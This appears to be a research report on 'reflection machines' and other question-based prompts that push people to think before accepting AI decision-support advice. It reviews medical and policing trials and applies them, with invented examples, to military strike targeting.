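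A reflection machine for the brigade would likewise need both the original reports and the strike-ranking software's output. Without the reports, it would have little to ask an officer who had just accepted the first item on the list.

Cornelissen had planned eight modules, which van Eerdt lists, and the prototype used three of them. The other five included modules that propose further tests, draw on earlier cases and set out the risks of the user's choice. The 2023 design again included proposals for further tests.

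### Inputs, sources, output and timing

Haselager and colleagues built their design around chronic low back pain, for which a Dutch clinic already uses a decision-support system. The system uses patients' questionnaire answers to estimate how likely each of three options is to help them: surgery, a combined physical and psychological programme, or no specialist treatment. Its formulas are based on how earlier patients were doing a year after treatment.

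In one example of the problem, a 40-year-old man has had back pain for more than a year. The pain gets worse after he walks 500 metres, spreads to both legs and eases when he rests, and he tends to lean forward. The system estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sends him to the combined programme. He becomes more cheerful, but the pain remains. Then a physiotherapist suggests spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal around the nerves. A scan confirms it, surgeons operate, and three months later he has no symptoms.

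A reflection machine could have asked the physiotherapist's question at the start. It would receive the patient's information, the system's recommendation and, optionally, data on the doctor's behaviour, such as time spent thinking, past decisions and preferred options. In a military headquarters, the behavioural data might include how long an officer kept the target's file open and how many recommendations in a row she had accepted. Such data need careful interpretation, since a fast decision may come from experience or inattention.

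The machine would then look for questions in three places:

- the weakest evidence for the decision that the user has accepted
- the strongest evidence for the alternative
- missing evidence that would have made a large difference, such as a useful test that nobody carried out.

In the back-pain example, the way the man walked was strong evidence for the alternative, and the scan was the missing test. To rank the evidence, Haselager and colleagues propose a probability model that favours observations with high information gain, which reduce uncertainty the most. The model was still only a plan at the time.

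In the example, though, a person thought of stenosis. A machine that used the same records as the decision-support system could have raised it only if the records included the relevant symptoms and somebody had entered stenosis as a possible cause. Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that the support system performs poorly on lesser-known conditions for which it has little data. The same problem applies to the brigade's missing option, which is to wait. If the designers of the reflection machine also overlook that option, the officer will get good questions about the three strikes but none about waiting.

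The developers of the 2022 prototype made its output questions rather than statements because they expected questions to engage people more. They allowed only one question per decision to avoid overloading the user. Haselager and colleagues add that the machine should stay simple, or it will become another black box whose designers share responsibility for what users decide.

For every decision, the 2022 prototype shows its question after the user has chosen but before the choice is final. People may stop paying attention to a question they see many times a day, so the developers suggest that later versions could show it only when a user seems to have decided without much thought or to have overlooked something important. Haselager and colleagues leave open when the question should appear, and the best moment is harder to find in a headquarters where time is short.

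### Ten kinds of question

The 2025 taxonomy by Fischer and colleagues gives designers a wider choice of subjects. It combines the categories that teachers use for Socratic questioning, a method of exposing assumptions through systematic questions, with a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about AI systems. The bank matches each question to a technique that can answer it. Fischer and colleagues reverse this process by turning a technique's output into a question. If a technique shows that a patient's age influenced a prediction most, the machine asks the doctor whether age matters for this patient, rather than reporting the finding as an explanation.

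The left-hand column of the table gives the ten subjects in plain words. The military questions are invented.

| What the question is about | A question before a strike |
|---|---|
| Data on this case | When did anyone last update the population figures for this street? |
| Relevance of the data | Do long tubes tell us much, if pipe trucks carry them too? |
| Data used to build the tool | Did the training pictures include villages? |
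| Step from data to recommendation | Do the vehicles outside show that a commander is inside? |
| Alternatives | What would change if we followed the launcher instead? |
| The user's own assumptions | What did you expect to find before you opened the file? |
| Preferences of those affected | Has the partner force that holds this village agreed to strikes there? |
| Consequences | Who depends on the road that the strike would block? |
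| Changes that would improve the outcome | Would a later hour or a smaller weapon put fewer people at risk? |
| Behaviour of the tool | Would this target still be listed if it scored two points lower? |

The question about preferences changes most between medicine and war. Targeting staff cannot ask the people in a targeted building what they want, as a doctor can ask a patient, so somebody else has to speak for their interests.

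An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher told Fischer and colleagues that they saw no obvious gaps in the list of questions, and three education researchers thought it would also suit teachers. These short, informal conversations did not test whether the questions improve decisions. Fischer and colleagues also warn that a question can steer people towards a bad decision. For example, "Did you consider that enemy commanders often use private houses?" is an argument for the strike phrased as a question. Nor do they want the questions to make users test the tool's accuracy, since developers and regulators should establish that before anyone relies on it.

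### Five questions about back pain

Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, put the taxonomy to use in a web-based prototype. It imitates the back-pain system and adds five questions, shown here in shortened form with the values from their examples:

1. Is the patient's age of 47 relevant, given that the warning threshold is 50?
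2. When did the patient have earlier surgery, and on which part of the spine?
3. How confident are you in your decision, given that the system's confidence in its top prediction is about 43%?
4. Does the prediction change your first judgement, and if so, why?
5. Could the patient's expectation of recovery change from "no" to "yes"? That would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from about 23% to 46%.

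The fourth question needs no data. The second is useful because it covers something the system lacks. The system takes earlier operations into account but not how long ago they happened, and a clinician may regard an operation from 20 years ago as negligible. Six spine specialists who saw the prototype had mixed views of its questions, which this report discusses later with the trial evidence.

To produce the fifth question, the program calculates predictions for every possible combination of inputs. The doctor chooses a treatment and says whether its predicted effectiveness should go up or down. The program then looks for the smallest change in the patient's data that has the largest effect on the prediction.

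Such a question is easy to misread as a claim about cause. The system predicts better results for patients who expect to recover, but persuading a patient to be hopeful wouldn't necessarily make the operation work. In targeting, the same kind of question could do harm. If a hurried officer is told that a strike would fall within the limits were the civilian estimate below five, the officer has a reason to look for a lower estimate. Questions in a military version should be about changes in the world, such as striking at a later hour, and never about changes to an entry in the file.

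The developers wrote the forms of these five questions in advance. To make the system more flexible, Fischer and colleagues propose a method that uses a language model:

1. The decision-support system makes a prediction.
2. A technique called LIME estimates how much each feature counted for or against it. LIME makes small changes to the inputs and observes how the prediction responds.
3. A prompt passes the prediction and both groups of features to a language model that runs locally. It asks for a concise question about why the user would choose this option despite the reasons against it.

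One resulting question is why the doctor would prefer non-surgical care despite the patient's expectations about recovery, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions. This question is easier to understand than a chart of feature weights, and it prompts the doctor to respond.

A few of the generated questions mentioned variables that were not in the data, such as the patient's haemoglobin level. In the 2025 taxonomy, the same researchers had advised against using language models to write the questions, because the results could be irrelevant or unreliable. They now suggest retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model consults reference material before it writes. This might improve the model's background knowledge, but the model could still mention a measurement that nobody took. A simpler safeguard would be to check each question against the list of recorded facts and block any that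 mentions something not on the list. Such mistakes are riskier in a headquarters, where "Have you considered the radar emissions?" could convince an officer that a sensor had detected some.

LIME also describes only how the tool reached its prediction. If the tool has no field for families living nearby, neither LIME nor the language model will produce a question about them from the case data. Fischer and colleagues expect writing questions to be even harder in open-ended conversations, where no fixed structure connects inputs to an outcome. Such conversations would include a planner's typed exchange with one of Maven's assistants.

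### A headquarters or a home

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the three sources from the 2023 design could work in a targeting cell. Suppose software recommends a strike on a house it has marked as an enemy headquarters. Before the staff consider any reports about this house, they put the probability that it is a headquarters at 0.30. Three reports then come in.

| Report | Likelihood ratio |
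|---|---|
| An intercepted radio call places a commander at the house | 6 |
| Military vehicles are parked outside | 2.5 |
| Observers have seen families going in and out | 0.4 |

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that report if the house is a headquarters, divided by the probability of getting it if the house is not. A ratio above 1 supports the recommendation, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To combine the reports, the program converts the starting probability into odds (0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43) and multiplies the odds by each ratio. The result is 0.43 × 6 × 2.5 × 0.4, or about 2.57, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72.

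Multiplying like this assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that once we know what the house is, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the others. This assumption can easily fail. For example, if the vehicles belong to the people heard on the radio, the two reports overlap. In the extreme case, the vehicle report adds no information and the probability is only 0.51.

The weakest evidence for the strike can mean the evidence that carries the least weight or the evidence whose failure would lower the probability most. The vehicles are weakest in the first sense because they carry less weight than the intercept. But if the vehicles turn out to be irrelevant, the probability falls to 0.51, whereas if the intercept turns out to be wrong, it falls to 0.30, the staff's starting estimate. A builder should have the machine ask about the intercept, because the recommendation depends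 on it more than on anything else.

The report of families is the strongest evidence for the alternative, and without it the probability would be 0.87. The strike might also kill the families, which matters more than what their presence indicates about the building's use, so the question has to cover both.

To choose which missing evidence to ask about, the machine compares the checks that the staff could still make. A drone could look for guards and aerials, and would see them with a probability of 0.8 if the house is a headquarters and 0.2 if it is not. Seeing them would raise the probability that the house is a headquarters from 0.72 to 0.91, and not seeing them would lower it to 0.39. Another check might find the sign it looks for with a probability of 0.55 at a headquarters and 0.45 elsewhere. That would move the estimate only to 0.76 or 0.68, so the machine should ask about the drone.

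The officer would then see three questions, or the most important of them if time is short:

1. The case for a headquarters depends heavily on one radio intercept. Who confirmed the location, and what would you decide without it?
2. Observers have seen families at this house. How does that fit with a headquarters, and who would be inside at the time of the strike?
3. Nobody has checked for guards or aerials. Could a drone look before you decide?

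The third question is close to advice. It is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. A commander who requires a probability of at least 0.80 might approve the strike after a positive look raises it to 0.91, but not before. One who requires 0.95 would refuse either way, so the drone would be better used elsewhere. Even a probability of 0.91 does not show whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

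These probabilities look more exact than they are. If the intercept's ratio were 3 instead of 6, the result would be 0.56, and if it were 12, the result would be 0.84. A recommendation to strike might change with the probability, but the three questions would stay the same because the intercept would still matter most. Data can therefore be good enough for choosing questions even when they are too rough for recommending a strike.

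### Reflecting on values together

The questions about the house cover only the facts and take the standard for a strike as given. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that people also reconsider the standard, with help from software. A human and a program would jointly examine whether the system they form still serves a value such as fairness.

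They organise this as a four-step loop borrowed from self-managing software: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four steps draw on a shared body of knowledge, which follows a philosophical method called wide reflective equilibrium. People using this method, which comes from the work of John Rawls, revise general principles, judgements about particular cases and background theories in the light of one another until all three fit together. In software, a principle might become a rule or a measurement, and the judgements might become a collection of past decisions that people found acceptable.

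The worked example is an imaginary negotiation assistant. Its user wants to be fair to a poorer counterpart and chooses the principle that the needier side should get more. The assistant plots every bid by its estimated value to each side. When the counterpart turns down an offer that clearly favours them, the assistant reports that they seem to want an equal deal. The user asks the counterpart why and learns that the offer hurt their pride. The user then adds a side job that the counterpart can do in return, which makes the deal equal and still meets the counterpart's needs.

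In the brigade, a reflection machine might ask an officer about waiting before a single strike. In joint reflection, the staff would look at a month of strikes and ask whether speed should determine the ranking at all. The software could report how often the fastest option also had the highest expected civilian harm. The staff might decide that speed should come first only when a launcher is about to fire, check that rule against past decisions they still approve of, and have the ranking changed. Jonker and colleagues would have the system log the change and the reasons for it. They insist that a human make the final decision, because people would probably lose their moral understanding of a system that adapted on its own, and the tracing condition requires that understanding.

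The chapter by Jonker and colleagues offers a framework and an imaginary system, so there is no evidence yet that joint reflection works. Measuring a value is also risky, because staff may start to pursue the measurement instead of the value. Jonker and colleagues accept that a mathematical criterion for fairness is not enough and that people have to discuss the concept themselves. In their example, the counterpart can object to a bad offer, which the people living beside the launcher cannot do. Joint reflection also takes hours, so it belongs between operations, whereas a reflection machine can present its question just before a decision.

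### What a military version would need

None of the prototypes described here is military. Haselager and colleagues mention warfare among the fields where algorithms already help prepare decisions, but the further uses they propose are in law, finance and policing. Their design would probably transfer to a military headquarters more easily than the data it relies on.

The back-pain system can weigh evidence because the clinic knows which earlier patients improved. To estimate the likelihood ratios for the house, a force would need records of many buildings whose real use it later established, and of the reports its staff had beforehand. It could collect some from captured buildings, exercises with known answers and old cases that investigators have settled. Each source is selective. Troops capture only some kinds of building, and exercises contain only the deceptions their designers thought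 of.

Medical categories are also more stable than military ones. A patient's age does not change because a clinic uses it to predict results, but an enemy who learns that parked vehicles reveal a headquarters will park elsewhere, making the ratio of 2.5 wrong. Enemy commanders may also move into a family home for one night, so that both labels are true for a while. Somebody would need to review a military reflection machine's ratios regularly, and the machine should show the officer how old the ratios are.

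Feedback is also harder to get for a military staff than for a clinic, which can follow up patients whether or not they had surgery. A strike may bury the evidence of what a building was, and the staff may never find out about the buildings it spared. A force that investigates only the places it strikes will learn too little about the targets its tools miss, much as the physicians in the false-label experiments learned too little from the patients they left untreated. Following up a random sample of rejected targets would help.

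Researchers find it hard to set up a good test even outside the armed forces. *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (Fischer et al., 2026) mentions a planned study that still lacks a suitable decision task.

A force could start without any of these data. Operations officers, analysts and lawyers could write a few fixed questions for each type of decision, using the ten subjects as a guide. For strikes, one question should always be which options are missing from the list. The next version could insert details already in the files into the questions, such as the date of the latest image or the number of independent sources. A rule that triggers a question whenever a recommendation depends on a single source needs no likelihood ratios. The machine could rank evidence by weight once the force had enough settled cases to estimate the weights.

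Fixed questions are the simplest to build and probably the easiest to ignore. Officials reportedly ignored general warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A question that named the school's new play area would have been harder to dismiss, but to ask it, the machine would have needed access to the file where an analyst had recorded the play area.

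## What experiments show about making people think before they accept advice

Even a specific question is useful only if it changes what people decide or how well they understand the decision. The direct tests of reflection machines are small student projects and one small set of interviews. Larger trials of related designs, such as having people record their own answer before they see the machine's, have produced conflicting results.

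### Students, police officers and spine clinicians

Van Eerdt tested whether a reflection machine strengthens people's sense of agency, meaning their feeling of control over their actions and the consequences. Participants worked through two medical and two legal cases, each with a machine recommendation. In one medical and one legal case, a prepared question followed their answer. They then rated statements such as "I made my diagnosis completely independently" on a seven-point scale. Of the 42 people who opened the questionnaire, 20 finished it, eight of them medical students.

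The medical students felt slightly less in control when they got a question, by 0.06 points in the medical cases and 0.48 in the legal ones. None of them changed an answer. The other students felt more in control with a question, by 0.60 points in the legal cases. For the medical cases, the thesis reports a gain of 0.49, but its component scores give 0.23. Van Eerdt acknowledges that there were too few participants to draw a firm conclusion. The design also compared different cases with each other, so differences between the cases could explain the results.

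*The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making* compared medical students' use of a decision-support system with a reflection machine and with questions irrelevant to the case. This was a better comparison because any interruption might make people think again, and the irrelevant questions help to separate the effect of a question's content from the effect of the pause. The students seemed to prefer the reflection machine and to feel more in control with it, and it may have affected their final decisions, but the sample was again small. Van der Drift (2021), in *Falsification Machines and Meaningful Human Control*, reports only a trend towards more human control. The blackjack study, *Falsification Machines*, did not establish that its questions increased players' sense of agency.

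In *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine* (Venhuizen, 2022), five Dutch police officers watched 20 short videos of pedestrians and said whether they would search a highlighted person for weapons. After most decisions, they saw a prompt, such as a question about how certain they were, statistics about the local population, or a summary of their earlier choices. On average, the officers ranked the most generic prompt, "Are you sure you want to frisk this individual?", as the most relevant.

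The experiment measured which prompts the officers preferred, because nobody could say which searches were right. Officers changed a decision after a prompt in only four of the 20 cases, and Venhuizen thinks one of those changes was a misunderstanding. Another change shows how a prompt can do harm. An officer had decided not to search a person who was walking down stairs and doing nothing unusual, but switched to a search after the prompt stated that 95% of weapon carriers in this population carried luggage.

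All these statistics were invented, but the officer's mistake is realistic. Venhuizen told participants that 70% of the population owned a weapon, and a prompt in the student version of the test gave 90% as the share of passers-by with luggage. With those figures, seeing luggage raises the probability of a weapon only from 70% to 74% (0.95 × 0.70 / 0.90). A targeting officer could make the same mistake after reading that most enemy headquarters have vehicles outside, if most ordinary houses do too.

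Fischer and colleagues report that the six spine clinicians who saw the back-pain prototype generally thought its questions would not particularly help them reflect. They already routinely considered some of the factors, such as earlier operations, and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important. But they thought the questions could serve as reminders when a clinician is less focused, for example at the end of the day. The questions might also help novices understand the system instead of just following its prediction.

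Fischer and colleagues drew five features of an effective question from these interviews. The military examples are invented.

- **It fits the context.** A question about nearby houses is pointless if the launcher is in open desert.
- **It covers something outside the user's standard reasoning.** An operations officer always checks the range, but might not ask who moved in last night.
- **The user can answer it and act on the answer.** Asking about waiting helps only if a drone can stay overhead.
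- **It comes at the right time.** A question about the source of a report is of little use once the aircraft has released its weapon.
- **It does not demand too much.** An officer with six more targets in the queue can't write a paragraph about each.

The clinicians gave opinions on a demonstration, and nobody tested their decisions. People are also bad at judging what they overlook, so the questions could be more useful than the clinicians thought. But their complaint about routine factors matters in practice, because experts will learn to ignore a reflection machine that asks about things they always check.

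### Other ways to interrupt a decision

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to record their own judgment first. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 trial by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, is often the starting point for later work. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) reports that the researchers delayed the machine's explanation, showed it only on request, or showed it only after people had decided. These designs could reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, but people liked the most effective ones least.

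*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) also reports that the benefit was greatest among people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. In a 2025 trial that gave people only partial explanations, de Jong and colleagues found that participants did the extra thinking when they felt able to reason alone, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing officers to think before they accept advice may therefore help them least in unfamiliar cases, when they most need the help.

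A gentler design phrases the machine's explanation as a question. In a 2023 study by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, this helped people judge whether statements were valid, according to Fischer and colleagues. The participants were judging claims in front of them, so the study supports asking about faulty reasoning more than asking about missing facts. Also in 2023, Federico Cabitza and colleagues studied a system that showed physicians evidence for and against a decision. Fischer and colleagues report that the physicians liked the chance to reflect but were no more accurate.

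A machine devil's advocate argues against whatever the user has chosen. The program in van Eerdt's legal cases questioned participants in roughly this way, treating every other answer as better than their own. Only one of the 20 participants changed an answer in response, which is too little evidence to judge the design. An advocate that objects to every decision gives the user no sign of which decisions are bad. De Jong warns that language models can be persuasive enough to strengthen the majority view in a group, so using one as the advocate for a whole staff could reinforce the view it is meant to challenge.

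Written provocations are short criticisms attached to particular suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to draw up shortlists with an AI that suggested factors for ranking the candidates. One group also saw a warning of up to two sentences beside each factor about its limits, risks or biases. The warnings could prompt critical thinking, but the study explored people's experience and did not show that the shortlists improved. That experience depended on how urgent and important the task was, people's own expertise and responsibility, and whether they could act on the warning.

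This design suits the brigade's problem because it gives staff a critique of the ranking rule. A note beside "time to strike" could explain that the factor does not account for civilian harm and that the list does not include waiting as an option. Staff would read the note while setting up the tool, when there is no target on the screen and they have more time to change the rule.

Questions seem to work better when combined with expert information. In *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023), 80 people considered whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. Participants reflected more often with a chatbot that combined questions and expert information than with one that only asked questions or only gave advice. In a later trial with people choosing a path in graduate school, users who kept expecting direct answers engaged about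 half as much as the others. Neither task included a machine recommendation that might be wrong, so the results can inform how questions are written but are not evidence about overreliance.

### Questions about a machine's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most like checking a course of action drafted by a language model. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group got no extra questions, while the others answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, what would happen if a step changed, or both.

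People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered "what if" questions. However, neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions, and combining the two kinds of question brought no reliable gain. Participants nonetheless rated the "what if" questions more helpful. Part of the gap between the two kinds may come from how specific they were, since a language model wrote the assumption questions for each step of the plan, while the "what if" questions came from a template.

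The trial's raw figures conflict with its statistical model. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group comes last, with odds of an accurate answer less than half those of people without questions. The model also reverses the order of the other groups and makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people did worse on them. Mislabelling accurate answers as inaccurate in the model would produce this pattern. If that happened, the assumption questions may have made people more accurate than having no questions did; otherwise, they may have made people less accurate.

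### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when a reliable system starts to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians working under supervision and 11 more experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier validation as 96%.

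The researchers then made the AI less accurate in stages. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers expected this cognitive forcing to help people reject wrong advice.

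Answering first brought no overall improvement. Across both groups, final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. In the last block, people who had answered first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. The AI was always wrong by then and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake matched the AI's answer. People who had answered first therefore agreed with wrong advice 48% of the time, and the others 35%, although both groups would have made some of those mistakes without any AI.

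Participants in the forcing group had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start. From the second block on, the first answers were more accurate than the final ones. The safeguard did make people form an independent judgment, but it failed to stop them from abandoning some correct judgments once they saw the advice.

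Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though their accuracy did not. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

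A short calculation shows why that would be a natural response. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that the two make their errors independently. When they disagree, the doctor should think the AI is right with this probability:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

So if the AI is 96% accurate, it is sensible for this doctor to defer to it on any single recording. More frequent disagreement between them is the evidence that its accuracy has fallen. The doctor should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, but with one that is always wrong on about eight in ten. The participants had to notice that increase themselves while also judging heart sounds.

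If officers record their own view before they see a recommendation, software could track how often the two differ, and the headquarters could investigate when the rate rises. The rise alone would not show the cause, which might be a software fault, a new kind of target or a tired shift. Schlicker and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals and developers monitor decision-support systems, because they can see patterns across many more cases than one physician can.

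### Why forcing helped in one trial and not in another

The comparison groups may explain part of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues describe the 2021 trial as comparing cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations, which can make people accept wrong advice. Schlicker and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with an AI that simply gave its answer first, so there may have been less acceptance of wrong advice for forcing to reduce.

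Lack of confidence is a stronger explanation than lack of skill, because the participants' first answers were better than their final ones. On average, participants rated their ability to interpret heart sounds at the middle of the scale, and nearly half had no professional experience. This explanation would agree with de Jong's finding that people think for themselves when they feel able to. However, Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results.

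The result may also depend on how the AI failed. This AI got steadily worse in the same order for everyone, so fatigue could have contributed to the decline. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people instead of warning them. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so a large benefit from forcing would probably have shown up. The apparent harm in the last block is less certain because it depends on ten recordings and 24 people in each group.

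The West Point cadets seldom switched to wrong advice, but all of them answered before seeing the advice, so their experiment can't show that answering first protected them. They also had a picture to check the advice against, whereas the physicians could only replay the recording they had already judged.

A plausible reading of these results is that a recorded first judgment needs support from new evidence. When an analyst and a tool disagree about a vehicle, asking the analyst to choose again mostly tests their self-confidence. A second image or a call to another unit could show which of them is right. No trial described here compared these two responses, but doing so would be more useful to a headquarters than another test of forcing alone.

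### What the prompts cost

The added time is the easiest drawback to estimate. At about 340 targets a day, the rate of the 2026 campaign against Iran, a one-minute question per target would take nearly six hours of officers' time daily. A large staff could share that work, but a single approving officer could not easily do it all. De Jong adds that organisations rewarding speed will be tempted to buy a rival tool without the questions.

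The trials by Buçinca and by Ghosh suggest that if a force picks the prompts its officers find least annoying, it may pick the less effective ones. Experienced officers may also take a prompt as doubt about their competence. De Jong considers adapting the prompts to each user, but the software would then have to assess each person's competence, and someone would have to decide who gets the prompts.

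Prompts could also make people reject good advice, although the evidence for this is thin. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was 90% accurate and participants' final answers were 81% correct, so they would have done better to follow it every time. But the 81% is an average across both groups, so it does not show that forcing lowered accuracy. In the writing trial, people without prompts rejected sound work slightly more often than people with them, but the difference could be due to chance.

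The effect on skill is the least understood drawback. De Jong argues that people may learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated warnings. They may also come to check the machine's advice only when prompted. If the force later removed the tool, its officers would have neither the prompts nor the habit of checking advice on their own. De Jong calls this an open question and notes that most trials of these designs last a single session, too short to answer it.

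Drosos and colleagues cite older work by Salomon on computer-assisted learning, in which periodic critical questions led to a lasting improvement in students' reading comprehension. Schlicker and colleagues think that requiring an independent assessment may help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in their trial. The effect probably depends on how much of the work the prompt leaves to the user. An officer who has to judge each image before seeing the label practises the whole task, and so gets more practice at noticing civilians than one who waits for a question about them.

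### From the laboratory to the command post

The West Point experiment did not compare any of these designs with an alternative, and the trials described here that made such a comparison did not use military personnel. The five police officers were the participants most like military personnel, but their responses showed only which prompts they preferred. Any case for using these designs in a headquarters therefore depends on how closely the work there resembles the tasks in the trials.

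The heart-sound result probably applies best to analysts who label objects in drone video, because they too make many similar judgments, choose between a few labels and may know the tool's tested accuracy. A force should expect a high accuracy figure to make analysts doubt themselves when the tool fails, even if they answer first.

The writing trial is the closer comparison to a commander choosing a course of action, because its participants had to find faults in a long, plausible plan. But unlike a commander, who has a staff and may have hours to decide, they worked alone, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The finding that specific questions about assumptions did better than template questions is worth testing in planning exercises, but it is too uncertain to justify a rule.

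These trials can't show whether a question would have led anyone to think of waiting, the option that the brigade missed, because participants could not propose an option that the designers had left out. The physicians chose between "normal" and "abnormal", the police officers between searching and not searching, and van Eerdt's students among four answers. Unlike an enemy, the patients whose hearts the physicians listened to were also not trying to deceive them.

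Rank could also change the results. Participants in the heart-sound trial could drop a correct answer without having to explain why, but an officer's superiors might see the view she recorded. That could make her more willing to defend it, or it could discourage her from recording a dissenting view at all. Only a trial inside a real chain of command could show which effect is stronger.

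## Fitting questions into staff work when time is short

A headquarters that wants to test such questions must first decide when to ask them. Questions asked early can still change the options, but the staff doesn't yet know the details of each target. If the staff waits, the questions can be based on the latest facts, but there is little time left to act on the answers.

### Four places to ask

The earliest time to ask a question is when the commander states the aim. Asking then takes a few minutes once and affects every later case. If someone had asked the brigade commander when he would rather watch a launcher than strike it beside houses, he might have told the staff to follow any launcher that wasn't about to fire. The stated aim matters a great deal because most Western armies aspire to mission command, in which, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making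 Process* explains, commanders centralise only their intent and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. But a question asked this early can't cover later changes, such as thirty people moving in.

The next opportunity comes before the staff sees the machine's options. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, Scale AI's assistant, which ran on GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked it for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. They noticed the flaw 30 minutes into play, but one player still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because they were slow to correct it.

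Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and they recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult the AI. Delaying access to the tool may not be enough, since this team had to wait for it and still anchored on its first answer. The staff should use the time to write down its own options and limits. In the heart-sound trial, people who answered before consulting the AI still gave up correct answers, so the written list is useful mainly as a record. If the list includes "keep watching" and the software's options don't, someone can ask why.

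When the staff compares options, officers from several fields are in the room with the evidence in front of them, so they can ask which options depend on the same doubtful report. But a new option at that stage requires more planning and another round of testing, which gives the staff a reason not to propose one.

Asking a question just before approval can still reveal what changed in the last hour. But by then the aircraft may already be in the air, and the commander can do little except approve, delay or refuse, so one short question about new facts works better than a discussion of alternatives. The brigade needed to ask about missing options early, and to check for new arrivals in the houses just before approval.

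### People who already do this work

Armed forces have long used people to question plans. A red team examines its own side's plans and assumptions, and may also work out how an enemy would respond. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, argues that red-team techniques can help at every step of US Army planning, although doctrine concentrates on the wargame and the comparison of options. Oren accepts that this may slow planning. The army started teaching red teaming in 2004 and cut funding for its red-teaming school in 2021.

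Time is one reason red teams are scarce. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) notes that formal teams take a long time to set up and that their more deliberate techniques can take several hours. It therefore also includes quick techniques that ordinary staff can use every day.

Even a good red team can fail to change a plan. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) recalls serving on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013. The team challenged the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Planners acknowledged the alternatives, but they had no procedure for turning them into contingency plans, and nobody had to show them to the decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber proposes presenting red-team findings to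 commanders as mandatory decision points and requiring planners to record why they set a finding aside.

Israeli military intelligence has a permanent unit of appointed dissenters, set up after the surprise attack of 1973. The unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* (The Times of Israel). The Cipher Brief reports that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff and that senior officials ignored two of its written assessments. The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to test assumptions instead of depending on a few contrarians. Superiors can easily discount people whose job is to object. But judging the unit fairly would also require a count of its false alarms, which these accounts do not give.

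Legal advisers have more influence because the law binds the commander. But they ask a narrower question, and the brigade's adviser came in only to review the drone strike. An adviser who had joined the discussion of the aim could have asked whether to wait.

A Dutch method gives more attention to values. Van Baarle, De Bruijne and Van Loon (2022), in *Dilemmatraining aan de hand van het drie-kolommenmodel*, work through the case of a serviceman who organised flights in Afghanistan. A father wanted to fly home with his dead daughter in his arms, which the rules forbade. The group fills three columns with everyone affected, the arguments for one choice and the arguments for the other. Each participant then chooses, names the value behind the choice, and suggests how to limit the harm to what the other choice would have protected. The serviceman waits until the end to reveal that he refused,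 partly to protect the crew, and arranged a taxi.

Starting from two choices could hide a third. The step about limiting harm partly makes up for this, and it led to the idea of a flight without other passengers. The serviceman said afterwards that he had been fixed on refusing and that questions from a colleague in another platoon could have helped.

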